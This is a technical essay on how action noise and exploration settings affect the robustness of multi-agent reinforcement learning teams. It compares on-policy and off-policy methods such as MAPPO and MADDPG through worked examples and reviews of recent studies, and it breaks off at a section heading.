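Late in training, an agent that takes its favourite of five actions 99.9% of the time tries each of the others about once in 4,000 steps. If noise replaces a tenth of its actions with uniformly random ones, it takes each of the others about once in 50 steps, or 80 times as often. Two agents would each take a particular unusual action at the same moment 6,400 times as often. By then, MAPPO and HAPPO no longer train on data from their early, more random phase, so in the states that follow such actions, the agents depend on what their networks have retained from that phase and on how well they generalize.

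The damage from action noise depends on whether the team can recover. Suppose a disturbance occurs with a small probability p at each step of an episode of T steps. A team that recovers after m steps spends about pTm steps off course. A team that never recovers spends about ½pT² steps off course when pT is small. With p = 0.001 and T = 200, a team that recovers in five steps spends one step off course on average, compared with 19 for a team that never recovers. Doubling the length of the episode raises these averages to two and 70.

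At p = 0.1, a team that cannot recover stays on course for only nine steps on average. Episodes in the study by Li and colleagues last from about 80 steps for the robot hands to about 1,600 for the quadrotors, so any team that does reasonably well under this noise must recover from most disturbances.

In the resilience tests by Li and colleagues, some teams that coped with continuous disturbances failed to recover from the states they ended up in, often because they had seen few such states in training. Others recovered well once the disturbance stopped but failed while it lasted, because small errors kept leading them to choose the wrong actions. Practice in unusual states may therefore improve recovery without making a policy precise enough to work under constant noise.

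Disturbances also become more frequent as the team grows. With ε = 0.1 for each agent independently:

| Agents | Steps with at least one disturbed agent | Steps with two or more | Average wait for the first disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 5.3 steps |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 1.5 steps |
| 38 | 98% | 90% | 1.02 steps |

The number of agents that must act together matters more than the size of the team. Any strategy that needs all 38 agents to act as intended will fail almost immediately. But if an agent depends on only three neighbours, noise disturbs at least one of them in 27% of steps, whatever the team's size.

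### Broken coordination

Because all the agents act at once, no agent can compensate for a disturbed action in the same step. Teammates can respond in the next step, but they may respond as if the agent's policy had chosen the disturbed action. Suppose two robots have to cover two landmarks, and in training a robot that turned left always went on to the left landmark. Its partner learns to go right whenever it sees a left turn. If noise causes the turn, the partner still goes right, and both robots may end up at the same landmark.

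Agents that train together adapt to each other's behavior, so a team can be fragile when a disturbance changes how one of them acts. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this fragility to interactions that agents rarely encountered in training. They tested teams in StarCraft II battles, where each agent controls one unit. Most of the teams used QMIX, an off-policy method in which each agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. In one test, a randomly chosen agent received a slightly noisy observation at every step, and in 30% of steps a randomly chosen agent took a random legal action.

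Under this disturbance, the win rate of ordinary QMIX fell from 96% to 45% with three marines, from 93% to 83% with eight, and from 99% to 81% with a mixed team of ten. MAPPO teams in three scenarios fell from about 98% to between 75% and 82%. The smallest team's win rate fell most, probably because the test replaces at most one action per step, and one agent is a third of a three-marine team. Large teams would not have this advantage if the noise affected every agent independently. The test also combines two kinds of disturbance, so the drops do not measure the effect of action noise alone.

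In another test, Lee and colleagues disabled one of the eight marines. Ordinary QMIX then won 13% of its battles, while a QMIX team that had trained under disruptions won 87% with the same handicap. The second team's healthier marines moved to the front while weaker ones fell back, and the team concentrated its fire on one enemy. Most of the ordinary team's loss therefore came from its failure to reorganize, not from being one marine short.

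Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined how trained teams coordinate in 37 scenarios from seven groups of benchmarks, including StarCraft-style battles, Overcooked and simulated robots. They trained MAPPO and IPPO, a version in which each agent has its own critic, both with and without memory. Each set-up had ten seeds. They then estimated two quantities:

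- **Synchronous coupling** is the mutual information between two agents' actions at the same step, given both of their current observations. It measures how much one action helps to predict the other.
- **Temporal influence** measures how much one agent's past helps to predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past already reveals.

A scenario counted as positive if any agent in any set-up scored higher than the average for data with shuffled actions. Synchronous coupling appeared in 24 of the 37 scenarios and temporal influence in 30. All five scenarios from the first version of Overcooked had synchronous coupling, but only two had temporal influence. Of the three scenarios based on the newer StarCraft benchmark, none had synchronous coupling and two had temporal influence.

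Tessera and colleagues conclude that coordination frequently relies on "brittle, synchronous action coupling rather than robust temporal influence". Their counts give this only limited support. Twenty scenarios had both synchronous coupling and temporal influence, ten had only temporal influence, and four had only synchronous coupling. "Brittle" is also an interpretation, based on earlier work about agents that fail with unfamiliar partners. Their robustness test added noise to observations, not actions, and covered only two simple navigation tasks.

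The measure could also be low for a team whose entropy has collapsed, even if the team depends heavily on a convention. Mutual information requires variation. If two agents always choose the same pair of actions in a given situation, both actions are already certain, so neither helps to predict the other. Their synchronous coupling is then zero, even if the team fails whenever one of them deviates.

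### Large losses and low returns

A simple game shows why a large loss under noise does not always mean a low return. Forkel and colleagues use these payoffs to study conventions:

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 | Agent 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The team earns 2 if both agents always choose action 1, or if both always choose action 2. It loses 2 if one agent follows the first convention and the other follows the second. Separately trained partners in the card game Hanabi also do worse when their conventions don't match. If either agent chooses action 3, the team earns 1 whatever the other agent does. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) calls such an action robust, because either agent can guarantee coordination by choosing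 it.

Now suppose that noise independently replaces each agent's action, with probability ε, by one drawn uniformly from all three. Both actions survive with probability (1−ε)², exactly one does with probability 2ε(1−ε), and neither does with probability ε². If both agents intend action 1, the average payoffs in these cases are 2, (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = ⅓, and 5/9, the mean of the whole table. If both intend action 3, they are 1, 1 and 5/9. The expected returns are therefore

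V₁ = 2(1−ε)² + ⅔ε(1−ε) + (5/9)ε²

V₃ = (1−ε)² + 2ε(1−ε) + (5/9)ε².

At ε = 0.1, V₁ is about 1.686 and V₃ about 0.996. The first convention earns 69% more under this noise, so it is the more robust of the two under the definition that Li and colleagues use. It looks about 35 times as fragile when measured by the share of return lost to noise, which is 16% for the first convention and 0.4% for the second. The two earn the same return when 1−ε = (4/3)ε, or ε = 3/7, so the cautious convention becomes the better choice only when noise replaces more than about 43% of each agent's actions.

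A hostile disturbance reaches that point at a smaller ε. Suppose an adversary replaces only agent 2's action, with probability ε, and always picks the most damaging one. The first convention then earns 2 − 4ε and the cautious one still earns 1, so they are equal at ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.2, the first convention still earns more, 1.2 to 1. If the adversary controls agent 2 completely (ε = 1), the first convention earns −2.

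A policy may also be insensitive because it has learned very little. Thakur and Singhal (2026) found this in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, which studied teams controlled by a transformer, a neural network that processes the agents' observations as a sequence. The agents' order in the sequence should not affect what each agent does. Thakur and Singhal trained three agents to cover three landmarks, using a MAPPO-style method and three seeds. They then shuffled the order and added a training penalty that discouraged the network from responding to it.

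Without the penalty, shuffling the order changed 50% of the agents' preferred actions, and all three agents preferred the same action in 19% of steps. With a penalty weight of 0.01, shuffling changed only 20% of preferred actions, but all three agents preferred the same action in 74% of steps. With a weight of 0.05, the figures were 11% and 88%. The network had become less sensitive to order largely by favoring the same action for every agent, even though agents that need to spread out should often move differently.

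With four agents, a penalty weight of 0.01 led to complete action collapse. Every agent chose the same action at every step, and shuffling had no effect. This run had the highest return of the six four-agent runs, −28 compared with −58 without the penalty. Another completely collapsed run, with a weight of 0.05, had the lowest return, −82. Each setting had only one seed, so these returns are weak evidence about whether collapse helps or harms the team.

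Action collapse is different from entropy collapse. A team can have zero entropy while each agent takes a different action, and agents that all have the same most likely action can still sample quite randomly. Thakur and Singhal did not test action noise either, but their result applies to any test that scores a policy by how little it changes under a disturbance. A policy that ignores its surroundings can pass such a test, so the test must also measure the return under disturbance.

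### Deterministic execution and training exposure

Both conventions in the payoff game are deterministic, so both have zero entropy. Entropy therefore cannot explain why noise lowers the payoff by 16% under one convention and by 0.4% under the other.

Making the first convention more random lowers the team's return both with and without action noise. Suppose each agent means to choose action 1 but picks uniformly at random 10% of the time. Without noise, the team earns 1.686 instead of 2. With noise at ε = 0.1, each agent avoids both sources of error only 81% of the time, and the return falls to 1.435. The random team loses 0.25 to the noise, compared with 0.31 for the deterministic team, so it looks slightly less sensitive. It still earns less because its own errors add to the disturbance.

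More generally, Lee and colleagues prove that a Dec-POMDP with a fixed disturbance is equivalent to another Dec-POMDP with different dynamics and rewards. Since every Dec-POMDP has an optimal deterministic joint policy, for each fixed disturbance some deterministic joint policy is optimal. This extends part of Tessler and colleagues' single-agent result to teams. It does not cover an adversary that adapts whenever the team changes its policy, against which unpredictability might be useful.

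Agents with too little memory are an exception. Suppose a robot has to go through a door and receives the same observation just to the left and just to the right of it. In training it always arrives from the left, so it learns to go right. If a disturbance pushes it past the door, it keeps driving into the wall on the far side. A policy that goes left 10% of the time would get back in ten steps on average. The result about deterministic policies doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that agents can use their whole history.

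Li and colleagues found a similar problem in their case studies, where policies failed to distinguish situations that looked alike but needed different responses. Ordinary training may give agents little reason to use memory to tell such situations apart. When Tessera and colleagues trained agents without disturbances, memory reliably improved returns in only 16 of the 37 scenarios.

Randomness has a different effect during training, because it influences which policy the agents learn. With a Gaussian policy, PPO maximizes roughly Q(μ) − ½|Q″|σ² near a peak. Suppose one peak has a height of 10 and a curvature of 100, and another has a height of 9 and a curvature of 1:

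| Standard deviation in training | Value of the sharp peak | Value of the flat peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.88 | 9.00 |
| 0.14 | 9.02 | 8.99 |
| 0.20 | 8.00 | 8.98 |

A policy with σ = 0.2 does better on the flat peak, while one with σ = 0.05 does better on the sharp peak. If the policy's randomness fades while it can still move between the peaks, training may lead it to the sharp one. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 at execution then reduces the return to 8, compared with 8.98 on the flat peak. In this case, entropy loss leads to fragility by changing where the policy ends up. Restoring the randomness after training, so that the policy also samples with σ = 0.2, would lower the return further, to 6.

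The StarCraft results also suggest that robustness depends on training. The two QMIX teams that won 13% and 87% of their battles with one marine disabled both choose the action with the highest estimated value, so two teams that are deterministic at execution can differ greatly in robustness. The disruptions in the better team's training included hidden observations as well as altered actions, so the comparison does not show which kind of experience mattered most.

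Under Li and colleagues' explanation, the entropy of the finished policy is therefore a poor guide to its robustness. It is more useful to know which disturbed states and interactions the team experienced, and whether it learned to do well in them.

### The linear-quadratic case

Exposure to noise does not always change what an agent should learn. In the linear-quadratic problem, a standard model in control theory, the state x moves to Ax + Bu after the joint action u, and each step has a penalty of xᵀCx + uᵀRu. Here every agent sees the full state, so the team can act as one controller. Noise adds a random vector ξ to the action, with mean zero and a covariance Σ that does not depend on x or u.

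The lowest achievable future cost has the form xᵀPx plus a constant. The expected cost of choosing u is then

xᵀCx + uᵀRu + γ(Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu) + tr[(R + γBᵀPB)Σ] + constant.

The terms that multiply ξ by x or u average to zero, so the noise enters only through the trace. Since the trace does not depend on u, the best action is the same linear function of the state, u = −Kx, with or without noise. The trace equals the curvature loss ½ tr(HΣ), with H = 2(R + γBᵀPB), and this formula is exact here for noise of any size.

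The simplest example is x′ = x + u with a cost of x² + u² and no discounting. The optimal controller is u = −0.618x, and action noise with variance σ² raises the average cost by 2.618σ² per step. The disturbed action itself adds σ², and the states that follow add 1.618σ². Errors do not accumulate, because the controller removes 62% of any deviation at each step. Most of the added cost still comes after the disturbed action, and training with noise cannot reduce it.

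Replacement noise, the kind that Li and colleagues used, raises the best coefficient from 0.618 to 0.636 if a random action with mean zero replaces the controller's action 10% of the time. The controller sometimes can't correct a deviation, so it should correct more strongly when it can.

In tasks close to this model, fully trained MAPPO and MADDPG teams should therefore be about equally robust, whatever noise each experienced in training. The argument fails when actions reach their limits, agents see only part of the state, or a small error causes a sudden change such as a collision. Robot hands that grip and release objects and quadrotors that can hit each other are far from linear-quadratic, so exposure to noise in training could matter a great deal for them. A voltage network that stays near its normal operating point may be closer to the model, so exposure may matter much less there.

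## What exploration noise does in off-policy training

A trained MADDPG team normally runs without exploration noise, so the noise can make the team more robust only by changing what the actors learn during training. The most plausible way this could happen depends on how many rewards the critic's training target adds up before it switches to an estimate, a setting that Li and colleagues leave out of their explanation.

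### One MADDPG training step

With the default settings of Li and colleagues and continuous actions, a training step goes roughly like this:

1. Each actor outputs its action μᵢ(oᵢ), and the algorithm adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The environment executes the noisy joint action a and returns a reward and a new state.
2. The replay buffer stores the observations, the noisy actions and the reward. It holds 5,000 entries, and new ones replace the oldest.
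3. The algorithm draws 1,000 entries from the buffer at random. For each one it computes a target y, which is an estimate of the return that followed, and it adjusts the critic so that Q(s, a) moves closer to y.
4. It adjusts each actor so that its output moves in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises.
5. It keeps slow-moving copies of the actors and the critic, called target networks, and moves them 0.5% of the way towards the current networks. The targets come from these copies, so they don't jump with every update.

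The simplest target uses a single reward. CleanMARL's *Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, the documentation of a teaching library, gives it as

y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(o′₁), …, μ′(o′_N)),

where the primes on Q and μ mark the target networks. The next actions in this formula have no noise. Once training has converged, the critic therefore satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, μ(o′))]

for every joint action a that it has enough data on. The noisy behaviour policy determines which actions those are. It does not change their values, which always assume that the team will act without noise from the next step on.

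Noise also enters the actor update, though less obviously. Agent i follows the slope of Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) with respect to its own action, evaluated at the noise-free value aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ). In the original algorithm of Lowe and colleagues, the teammates' actions in Q come from the buffer and include their noise. Each agent therefore looks for the action that works best on average with slightly erratic partners. This changes little in smooth tasks, but a drone might learn to leave more room beside a neighbour that jitters.

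| Stage | Noise present? |
|---|---|
| Executed and stored actions | Yes |
| Joint action that the critic takes as input | Yes |
| Next actions in the one-step target | No |
| Agent's own action in the actor update | No |
| Teammates' actions in the original actor update | Yes |
| Execution after training | No, unless someone leaves it on |

The code reflects this division. Li and colleagues used the HARL library as one reference for their settings. PKU-MARL's *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents HARL as the official implementation of HAPPO and related algorithms, and the library also includes MADDPG. In Hewlett Packard's copy, documented in *harl.algorithms.actors package*, the function that picks actions has a switch to turn noise on or off. The function that picks actions for the target has no such switch, and MADDPG inherits both functions.

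Leaving the switch on during the robustness tests would probably not have helped, since a team's own noise adds to the disturbance.

### Practice with disturbed actions

The noise gives the team some experience of actions that go slightly wrong. The critic learns the value of these actions, and the actors learn what to do in the states that follow. This helps prepare the team for small disturbances, but those in the tests by Li and colleagues are much larger. If an agent intends action 0 in a range from −1 to 1, Gaussian exploration noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts the action by more than 0.5 about once in 1.7 million steps. Uniform replacement noise with ε = 0.1 shifts it that far once in 20 steps.

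The gap is smaller for states, because small errors can add up. Twenty independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, produce a total deviation with a standard deviation of 0.45 if they go uncorrected. A MADDPG team may therefore have learned how to act in the states that a large disturbance leads to, even though it has hardly ever encountered such a disturbance.

The agents do take very large random actions before training starts. HARL first fills the buffer with random actions, according to Hewlett Packard's *harl.runners package*, and Li and colleagues set this warm-up to 50,000 steps. But if their buffer size also counts single steps, the buffer holds only the last 5,000 of these when training starts, and new steps replace them all within another 5,000. At that size, the buffer holds about three quadrotor episodes or 25 voltage episodes. Lowe and colleagues stored up to a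 million steps, which is also the default in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used single-agent library, according to its *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.off_policy_algorithm*.

If that reading is right, MADDPG learned mostly from recent data in this comparison, much as MAPPO does, so stored data from older policies is unlikely to explain MADDPG's robustness late in training.

The noise could also steer the actors away from sharp peaks, if the critic network is too coarse to represent them. Suppose the critic fits only a straight line to the returns across the width of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the slope of

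Q̄(μ) = E[Q(μ + σz)],

which is the value of aiming at μ and missing by a random amount. The actor then climbs this averaged curve, on which sharp peaks are lower. In the earlier example with a sharp and a flat peak, noise of 0.1 lowers the sharp peak only from 10 to 9.5, so the actor would still prefer it to the flat one at about 9. A critic with finer resolution would show the actor the true peak, and then the noise would not matter at all. I​t is hard to build a large robustness advantage on this effect.

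### Twenty logged rewards

Li and colleagues did not use the one-step target by default. They set the number of "TD steps" (temporal-difference steps, the number of rewards in the target) to 20. The library coax writes out the general form of such a target for actors like MADDPG's. With 20 steps it is

y = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ¹⁹rₜ₊₁₉ + γ²⁰Q′(sₜ₊₂₀, μ′(oₜ₊₂₀)).

Researchers use longer targets because they bring real rewards to the critic faster than a chain of estimates does. As a side effect, the critic learns the average return over the noise in the next 19 joint actions. The team chose all of those actions with noise, and the rewards from rₜ₊₁ to rₜ₊₁₉ also depend on them, but the critic takes only the joint action aₜ as input.

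At step t+20 the formula switches to a noise-free action. But the value of that action comes from the same critic, so it too assumes that 19 noisy actions will follow. Writing N for a noisy action and C for a clean one, the critic values aₜ followed by

N N … N (19 times), C, N N … N (19 times), C, …

and so on until the episode ends. In other words, the critic evaluates a policy in which 19 of every 20 actions are noisy. With a one-step target, every later action is a C.

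This matters when noise is costlier in some places than in others. Suppose a risky route saves 0.3 per step compared with a safe one, but each noisy action on it costs 0.5 on average because of occasional accidents. Ignoring discounting:

| Rewards in the target | Noisy share of later actions | Accident cost per step in the critic's estimate | Route with the higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | Risky |
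| 5 | 80% | 0.40 | Safe |
| 20 | 95% | 0.475 | Safe |
| 25 | 96% | 0.48 | Safe |

If noise reduced the return by the same amount everywhere, it would lower all the estimates equally and would not change the choice of route. This happens in the linear-quadratic problem, where every target length leads to the same controller.

Li and colleagues tried targets of 5, 20 and 25 steps. All three lie on the same side of the divide in this example, so comparing them does little to show whether noise in the target protects a team. A one-step MADDPG run with the same exploration noise would be far more informative. If MADDPG's robustness advantage disappeared in that run, the advantage probably came from the long target.

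### Why nobody corrects for the noise

An uncorrected multi-step target is, strictly speaking, an error, since it evaluates the wrong policy. Several methods fix it by weighting the logged data. Xiao and colleagues describe two, Retrace and V-trace, which multiply later terms by

c = min(π(a)/b(a), c̄),

where π is the target policy, b is the behaviour policy that collected the data and c̄ is a cap. An action that the target policy would rarely take gets little weight. *Off Policy Correction For Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends V-trace to teams in a method called MA-Trace and gives a convergence guarantee. Its motivation is practical: when many machines collect data in parallel, their copies of the policy lag behind the one in training.

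HARL's MADDPG appears to apply no such weights. In Hewlett Packard's *harl.common.buffers package*, the on-policy buffer stores the log-probability of each action, but the off-policy buffer does not. The off-policy buffer marks where episodes end to compute n-step returns, and it supplies a separate discount for each sample because some targets are cut short. The critic's training function, in Hewlett Packard's *harl.algorithms.critics package*, takes rewards, next actions and these discounts, but no importance weights. If Li and colleagues kept this design, their critic learned the value of a mostly noisy policy.

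Applying Retrace here would completely change the result, because it would reduce the 20-step target to the one-step target, which has no later noise in it. MADDPG's target policy is deterministic, so a continuous action with any noise on it has zero probability density under that policy. Its weight c is therefore zero, and everything after the first step drops out. The team's caution may come from the statistical error.

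### Cliff walking

The standard illustration of this difference is the cliff-walking problem in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must cross a grid 12 squares wide from one bottom corner to the other, and the ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, while a path along the top row takes 17.

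The agent explores with an ε-greedy rule, meaning that it usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but picks at random with probability ε. Sutton and Barto use ε = 0.1. They compare two algorithms whose targets differ in one term:

- SARSA, which is on-policy: y = r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, exploration included.
- Q-learning, which is off-policy: y = r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a), which assumes that the agent will take the best action next.

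Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the cliff edge, while SARSA learns to stay away from the edge. During training, the agent moves at random 10% of the time, and a quarter of random moves on the edge lead over the cliff, so the risk of falling is 2.5% at each of the 11 exposed squares, counting the start. Roughly one in four attempts at the short path ends in a fall, so SARSA earns more during training even though its path is longer.

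This fits poorly with Li and colleagues' explanation, because the on-policy method learns to be safe and the off-policy method learns the risky path even though its exploration noise never fades. Persistent noise therefore does not protect an agent whose training targets leave the noise out. One-step MADDPG has the same structure as Q-learning, with the actor's output in place of the maximum, but with 20-step targets it is much closer to SARSA.

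Sutton and Barto also point out that SARSA, too, ends up on the shortest path if ε gradually falls to zero. This case resembles MAPPO and HAPPO. Their returns include the effects of their own randomness, as SARSA's do, but training can reduce that randomness, and then there is no longer a reason to avoid the edge.

A continuous version shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an agent chooses its distance d from a drop. Each unit of distance costs 1, and the agent loses 100 if Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ carries it over the edge. The expected cost is

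d + 100Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(−d/σ) is the probability that the noise exceeds d in the direction of the drop. For small σ this is lowest at

d = σ√(2 ln(100/(σ√(2π)))).

With σ fixed at 0.1, the best distance is 0.35. A MAPPO agent can also adjust σ. Reducing it makes accidents rarer, and that in turn makes it worthwhile to move closer. With an entropy bonus of weight β, the two stop shrinking when d = β. For β = 0.01 this gives a distance of 0.01 and a σ of about 0.002. Now suppose each policy runs without its own noise, and then with a disturbance of standard deviation 0.2:

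| Noise at the end of training | Distance from the drop | Cost, undisturbed | Cost, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1, fixed | 0.35 | 0.35 | 4.5 |
| σ = 0.01, after fading | 0.04 | 0.04 | 42 |
| σ = 0.002, held there by the bonus | 0.01 | 0.01 | 48 |

All three policies are deterministic when they run. The first policy's cost is nine times the second's without a disturbance, but about a ninth of the second's with one.

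In this form, the explanation by Li and colleagues makes sense. The fragility may come from noise that fades while the policy can still adapt to its absence, rather than from on-policy learning itself. An on-policy method with a fixed amount of noise should learn to keep its distance from a drop. How much this matters depends on how many of their tasks contain a similar hazard. Quadrotor collisions and dropped objects seem like good candidates.

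### Persistence is a setting

Off-policy algorithms do not have to keep their exploration noise throughout training, and many implementations don't. The toolkit garage starts its Gaussian exploration noise at 1.0 and by default reduces it steadily to 0.1 over all of training. RLlib, Ray's reinforcement-learning library, also has a Gaussian exploration class that reduces its noise over time. Stable-Baselines3 adds no action noise to its off-policy algorithms unless the user supplies some. Two researchers could both report results for "MADDPG" with quite different noise at the end of training and different targets.

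The main schemes differ in whether noise lasts and in whether it affects the value estimates:

| Method | Noise late in training | Noisy later actions in the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA with fixed ε | Constant | All |
| MAPPO, HAPPO | Whatever the policy retains | All, but with shrinking noise |
| MADDPG, one-step target | Constant, if so configured | None |
| MADDPG, 20-step target | Constant, if so configured | 19 of 20 |
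| MATD3 | Constant, if so configured | All |
| QMIX, one-step target | Floor on ε | None |
| SAC | Set by a target entropy | All |

MATD3 is the multi-agent version of TD3, a refinement of the single-agent algorithm behind MADDPG. TD3 adds noise to the next action inside the target:

y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(o′) + z), with z limited to a fixed range.

TD3 also takes the lower of two critics' estimates, which the formula omits. The smoothing noise usually has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is clipped at ±0.5. It is meant to stop the actor from exploiting narrow peaks caused only by the critic's errors, but it also makes the critic value a policy that is noisy at every later step, even with a one-step target. HARL's documentation shows that the TD3 classes replace MADDPG's function for target actions with their own. MATD3 would therefore be a convenient test of the cliff-walking argument. With one-step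 targets and the same exploration noise, it should learn more cautious behaviour than MADDPG. MATD3's second critic would complicate the comparison, so switching only the smoothing on and off would be a better test.

QMIX explores with the ε-greedy rule, and implementations typically reduce ε to a small minimum rather than zero. For example, XuanCe's *Configuration Examples* has a preset for DQN, the single-agent predecessor of methods like QMIX, that lowers ε from 0.5 to 0.01 over 100,000 steps, half of the training run. Because ε stays above zero, agents keep training with some of their actions replaced entirely by random ones, a disturbance that Gaussian noise of 0.1 almost never produces. But QMIX's usual target assumes that every agent will take its best action next, so the team experiences these replacements without learning to be cautious about them.

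Xiao and colleagues count this as an advantage of ε-greedy methods and call it "objective-invariant exploration", meaning that however much the agent explores, the policy it is trying to learn remains the best one for the undisturbed task. The same property is a drawback for a team that will face disturbances. Experience from exploration helps the team get back on course when recovery is possible, but to avoid something irreversible, such as a fall from a cliff, the team needs values that account for the risk beforehand.

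SAC, the single-agent method that HASAC extends to teams, samples the next action in its target from its own random policy. Hewlett Packard's documentation of the SAC critic includes a function that automatically adjusts the weight on entropy to reach a target. A common target is −1 nat per action dimension. For a plain Gaussian, that corresponds to

σ = exp(−1 − 1.42) ≈ 0.09,

which is nearly the same as MADDPG's 0.1. (SAC usually squeezes its actions into a bounded range, which makes the correspondence approximate.) However, the target applies to the average over many states. An agent can be very random where mistakes are harmless and precise next to a drop, so the same average amount of noise may leave a smaller safety margin than MADDPG's, which is equally large everywhere.

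How MAPPO's noise compares with MADDPG's standard deviation of 0.1 depends on the task. Li and colleagues tested entropy coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1, and their default of 0.01 makes MAPPO as noisy as MADDPG at a smooth peak with a curvature of 1. Next to the drop in the example above, the same coefficient leaves a standard deviation of only 0.002. The training logs could be checked to see which case is closer to a given task. If MAPPO teams were fragile even with a standard deviation near 0.1, fading noise could not be the explanation.

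### The costs of keeping the noise

A safety margin reduces performance when nothing goes wrong. SARSA's top-row path takes 17 moves when 13 would be enough. Too much training noise can even make a team less robust to the noise it later faces. In the earlier three-action game, a team that learns under 50% random replacement does best with the cautious action, which earns 0.89 on average compared with 0.81 for the first convention. At 10% replacement, the first convention would have earned much more than the cautious action.

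Strong noise also makes it harder to learn precise actions. Li and colleagues tried standard deviations from 0.001 to 1 for MADDPG, and warn that a lot of noise can push a well-trained policy into "low-value or unstable regions". At σ = 1, an agent that intends action 0 ends up at or beyond a limit of the action range in 32% of its steps. The loss from noise near a peak grows with σ², so ignoring the action limits, it is about 100 times as large at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.1.

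In a team, the data also become less relevant. With σ = 1, one agent's executed action falls within 0.1 of its intended action 8% of the time, but all six agents in a team do this at once only about once in four million steps. The critic then has almost no examples of the joint action the team will take after training, and must extrapolate from joint actions in which several agents were far from their intended actions. With σ = 0.1, all six are within 0.1 about 10% of the time. Li and colleagues found that the effect of more exploration on MADDPG depended on the task, and they recommend a moderate amount.

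Exploration can also affect behaviour after it has been reduced. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied 900 agents on a grid, all controlled by one shared DQN. Each agent repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. If both players cooperated, each received a reward of 1, and if both defected, each received 0. If only one defected, it received more than 1 and the cooperator received a negative reward. The agents sampled actions based on the estimated value of each action and a temperature, with higher temperatures making choices more random. The temperature fell throughout the 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then switched off learning and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps at a fixed temperature of 0.1, averaging over 30 seeds.

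Agents that had explored more cooperated less in the test. The drop was larger when the payoffs favoured defection more strongly. The gap between the estimated values of cooperating and defecting also shrank towards zero as exploration increased. The values stayed bounded, so training had not become unstable. Old data are unlikely to explain these results, because if every agent's experience went into the shared buffer of 90,000 entries, as Weng and Lee describe, the buffer covered only the last 100 steps.

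Some of the measured decline in cooperation may reflect indifference rather than a learned preference for defection. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent picks the better of two actions 73% of the time if their values differ by 0.1, but only 52% of the time if they differ by 0.01. As the gap shrinks, the cooperation rate approaches one half, whichever action the agents value more.

Weng and Lee attribute the fall in cooperation to the shared network, which has to fit the experience of all 900 agents without any information about how much they are exploring. When they gave each agent both the current temperature and a measure of training progress as extra inputs, cooperation no longer fell with exploration and even rose slightly. The temperature alone helped only at low and intermediate levels of exploration, and lowered cooperation at high ones. Splitting the agents into ten groups with separate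 networks also weakened the trend, but these agents cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to define collapse as cooperation below 15% for the groups, compared with 55% for the single network.

The way noise enters the values probably contributes. An agent here does not observe its neighbours' current actions, so their exploration affects its rewards under any target, even a one-step one. Weng and Lee also used five-step returns where they could, without correcting for exploration. Cooperation brings rewards over time if neighbours respond to it, and random actions weaken that response.

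The result does not transfer directly to MADDPG teams, because agents with one shared reward have no incentive to defect, as agents in a prisoner's dilemma do. The exploration also faded, so the experiment shows the after-effects of early noise rather than the effects of persistent noise. But agents with a shared reward can also give up on a joint action because their partners' exploration keeps spoiling it, and they may not try it again even after the noise is reduced.

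## What experiments show about on-policy and off-policy methods under action noise

The evidence that MADDPG copes better with action noise than MAPPO and HAPPO comes almost entirely from one large study. Li and colleagues trained teams with all three algorithms and then disturbed their actions, observations and environments. The results are stronger evidence for this ranking than for the explanation of it. Smaller comparisons of other on-policy and off-policy algorithms have no consistent winner.

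### 82,620 evaluations

The 18 tasks come from four simulated environments:

| Environment | Tasks | Agents | Steps per episode | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | Two hands | About 80 | Continuous |
| Quadrotors | 6 | One per quadrotor | About 1,600 | Continuous |
| Traffic | 3 | 25 sets of traffic lights, or a line of vehicles | About 1,000 | Discrete |
| Voltage control | 3 | 6, 22 or 38 inverters | About 200 | Continuous |

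The hands push blocks, stack them or throw an object to each other. The quadrotors fly in formation or swap places, sometimes among obstacles. These two environments account for two thirds of the tasks, so they dominate any average that weights tasks equally.

Li and colleagues started from default hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, and changed one at a time to get 34 configurations. With 18 tasks and five random seeds, that made 3,060 trained teams. They ran each team in 27 ways: once undisturbed, 13 times to measure robustness and 13 times to measure resilience. The resulting 82,620 evaluations took about 230,000 GPU hours. This calculation has no separate factor for the three algorithms, so it is unclear how the 34 configurations divide among them.

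Six of the 13 disturbances affect observations, six affect actions, and one changes the environment, for instance the size of the obstacles. The six action disturbances are the random, greedy and learned replacements described earlier, each applied either to every agent (ε = 0.1) or to one (ε = 0.2).

The two values of ε are hard to compare across tasks. Noise on all N agents at ε = 0.1 disturbs an average of 0.1N actions per step, while noise on one agent at ε = 0.2 disturbs an average of 0.2. These averages are equal for the two robot hands, but in the largest voltage task, noise on every agent disturbs 19 times as many actions as noise on one.

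### The ranking of the algorithms

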